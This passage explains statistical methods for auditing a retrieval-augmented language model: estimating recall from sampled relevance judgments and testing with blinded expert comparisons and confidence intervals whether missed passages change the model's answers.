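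Suppose that, after correction, there are 600 relevant passages in the top ten and 200 at ranks 11 to 50. The auditor judged one in 15 of the passages at ranks 51 to 500, so the 20 relevant ones in that sample represent about 300. The top ten then contain 600 of the roughly 1,100 relevant passages in the top 500, a recall of about 55%.

The random tail is meant to catch a large failure, and it can't extend this figure to the whole corpus. Even if none of its 4,000 passages is relevant, at 95% confidence there could still be an average of about 75 relevant passages per question below rank 500.

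The auditor then tests whether the missed passages change the model's answers. For each question with a confirmed miss, the model answers three times with its original ten passages plus the missed ones. It also answers three times with the original ten plus as many irrelevant passages as there were missed ones, because a longer prompt alone can change an answer. A second set of three answers with the same irrelevant passages shows how much the answers vary when the prompt stays the same. The test takes 1,800 answers if every question has a miss.

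An expert compares the sets without knowing which is which. A question counts as changed if at least two of the three answers with the missed passages agree on one conclusion and at least two of the three without them agree on a different one. The expert also compares the two sets without the missed passages, for a total of at most 400 comparisons. Questions with no confirmed miss count as unchanged.

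| Changed answers | Share | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 200 | 0% | 0% to 1.8% |
| 12 of 200 | 6% | 3.1% to 10.2% |

The upper limit for zero changes comes from the earlier formula for a sample with no hits, with an allowed error of 2.5%. For 12 changes, the lower limit is the rate at which 12 or more would occur 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is the rate at which 12 or fewer would. If the system answers 10,000 similar questions a month, 12 changes in the sample suggest the missed passages would change about 310 to 1,020 of those answers. If the two sets without the missed passages also differ on ten questions, most of the 12 changes may be ordinary variation.

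Comparing answers generated with and without the missed passages measures their influence, because those passages are the only planned difference between the two sets. Recall counts every missed passage equally, but missing one that repeats the retrieved evidence probably won't change the answer, while missing an exception can reverse it.

An auditor of a retrieval-augmented model has to find out how missing documents would have affected the conclusion, because the user sees only the conclusion. Litigation doesn't need this step because a party has to produce relevant documents whether or not they would change the outcome, and lawyers on the other side then read them and decide what to argue.

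The test can still overlook harm, because it covers only the missed passages that the auditor found and because an answer may stay the same if the model ignored an important passage. The expert should therefore also judge which answer is better and whether an unchanged answer should have changed.

A buyer's contract could require, for example, that missed passages change no more than 2% of answers. In a test of 200 questions, the system would pass if no answers changed, because the whole interval would be below 2%, and fail if 12 changed, because the whole interval would be above it. Even one changed answer would raise the upper limit to about 2.8%, leaving the result uncertain, and the auditor would need to test more questions.
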